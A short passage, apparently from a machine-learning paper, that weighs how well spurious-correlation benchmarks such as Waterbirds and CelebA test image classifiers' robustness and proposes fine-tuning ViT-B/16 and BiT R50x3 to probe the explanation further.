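This is weak support, because the digit is so easy to learn that nearly every network scores at chance, so the test cannot reveal moderate differences between them. Waterbirds is less extreme, since Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached a WGA of 38.4% even after training on a version without counterexamples. Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 on that version would test the explanation better.

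For CelebA, the three tests reveal very little, since a network could be insensitive to backgrounds and textures and still misclassify blond men.
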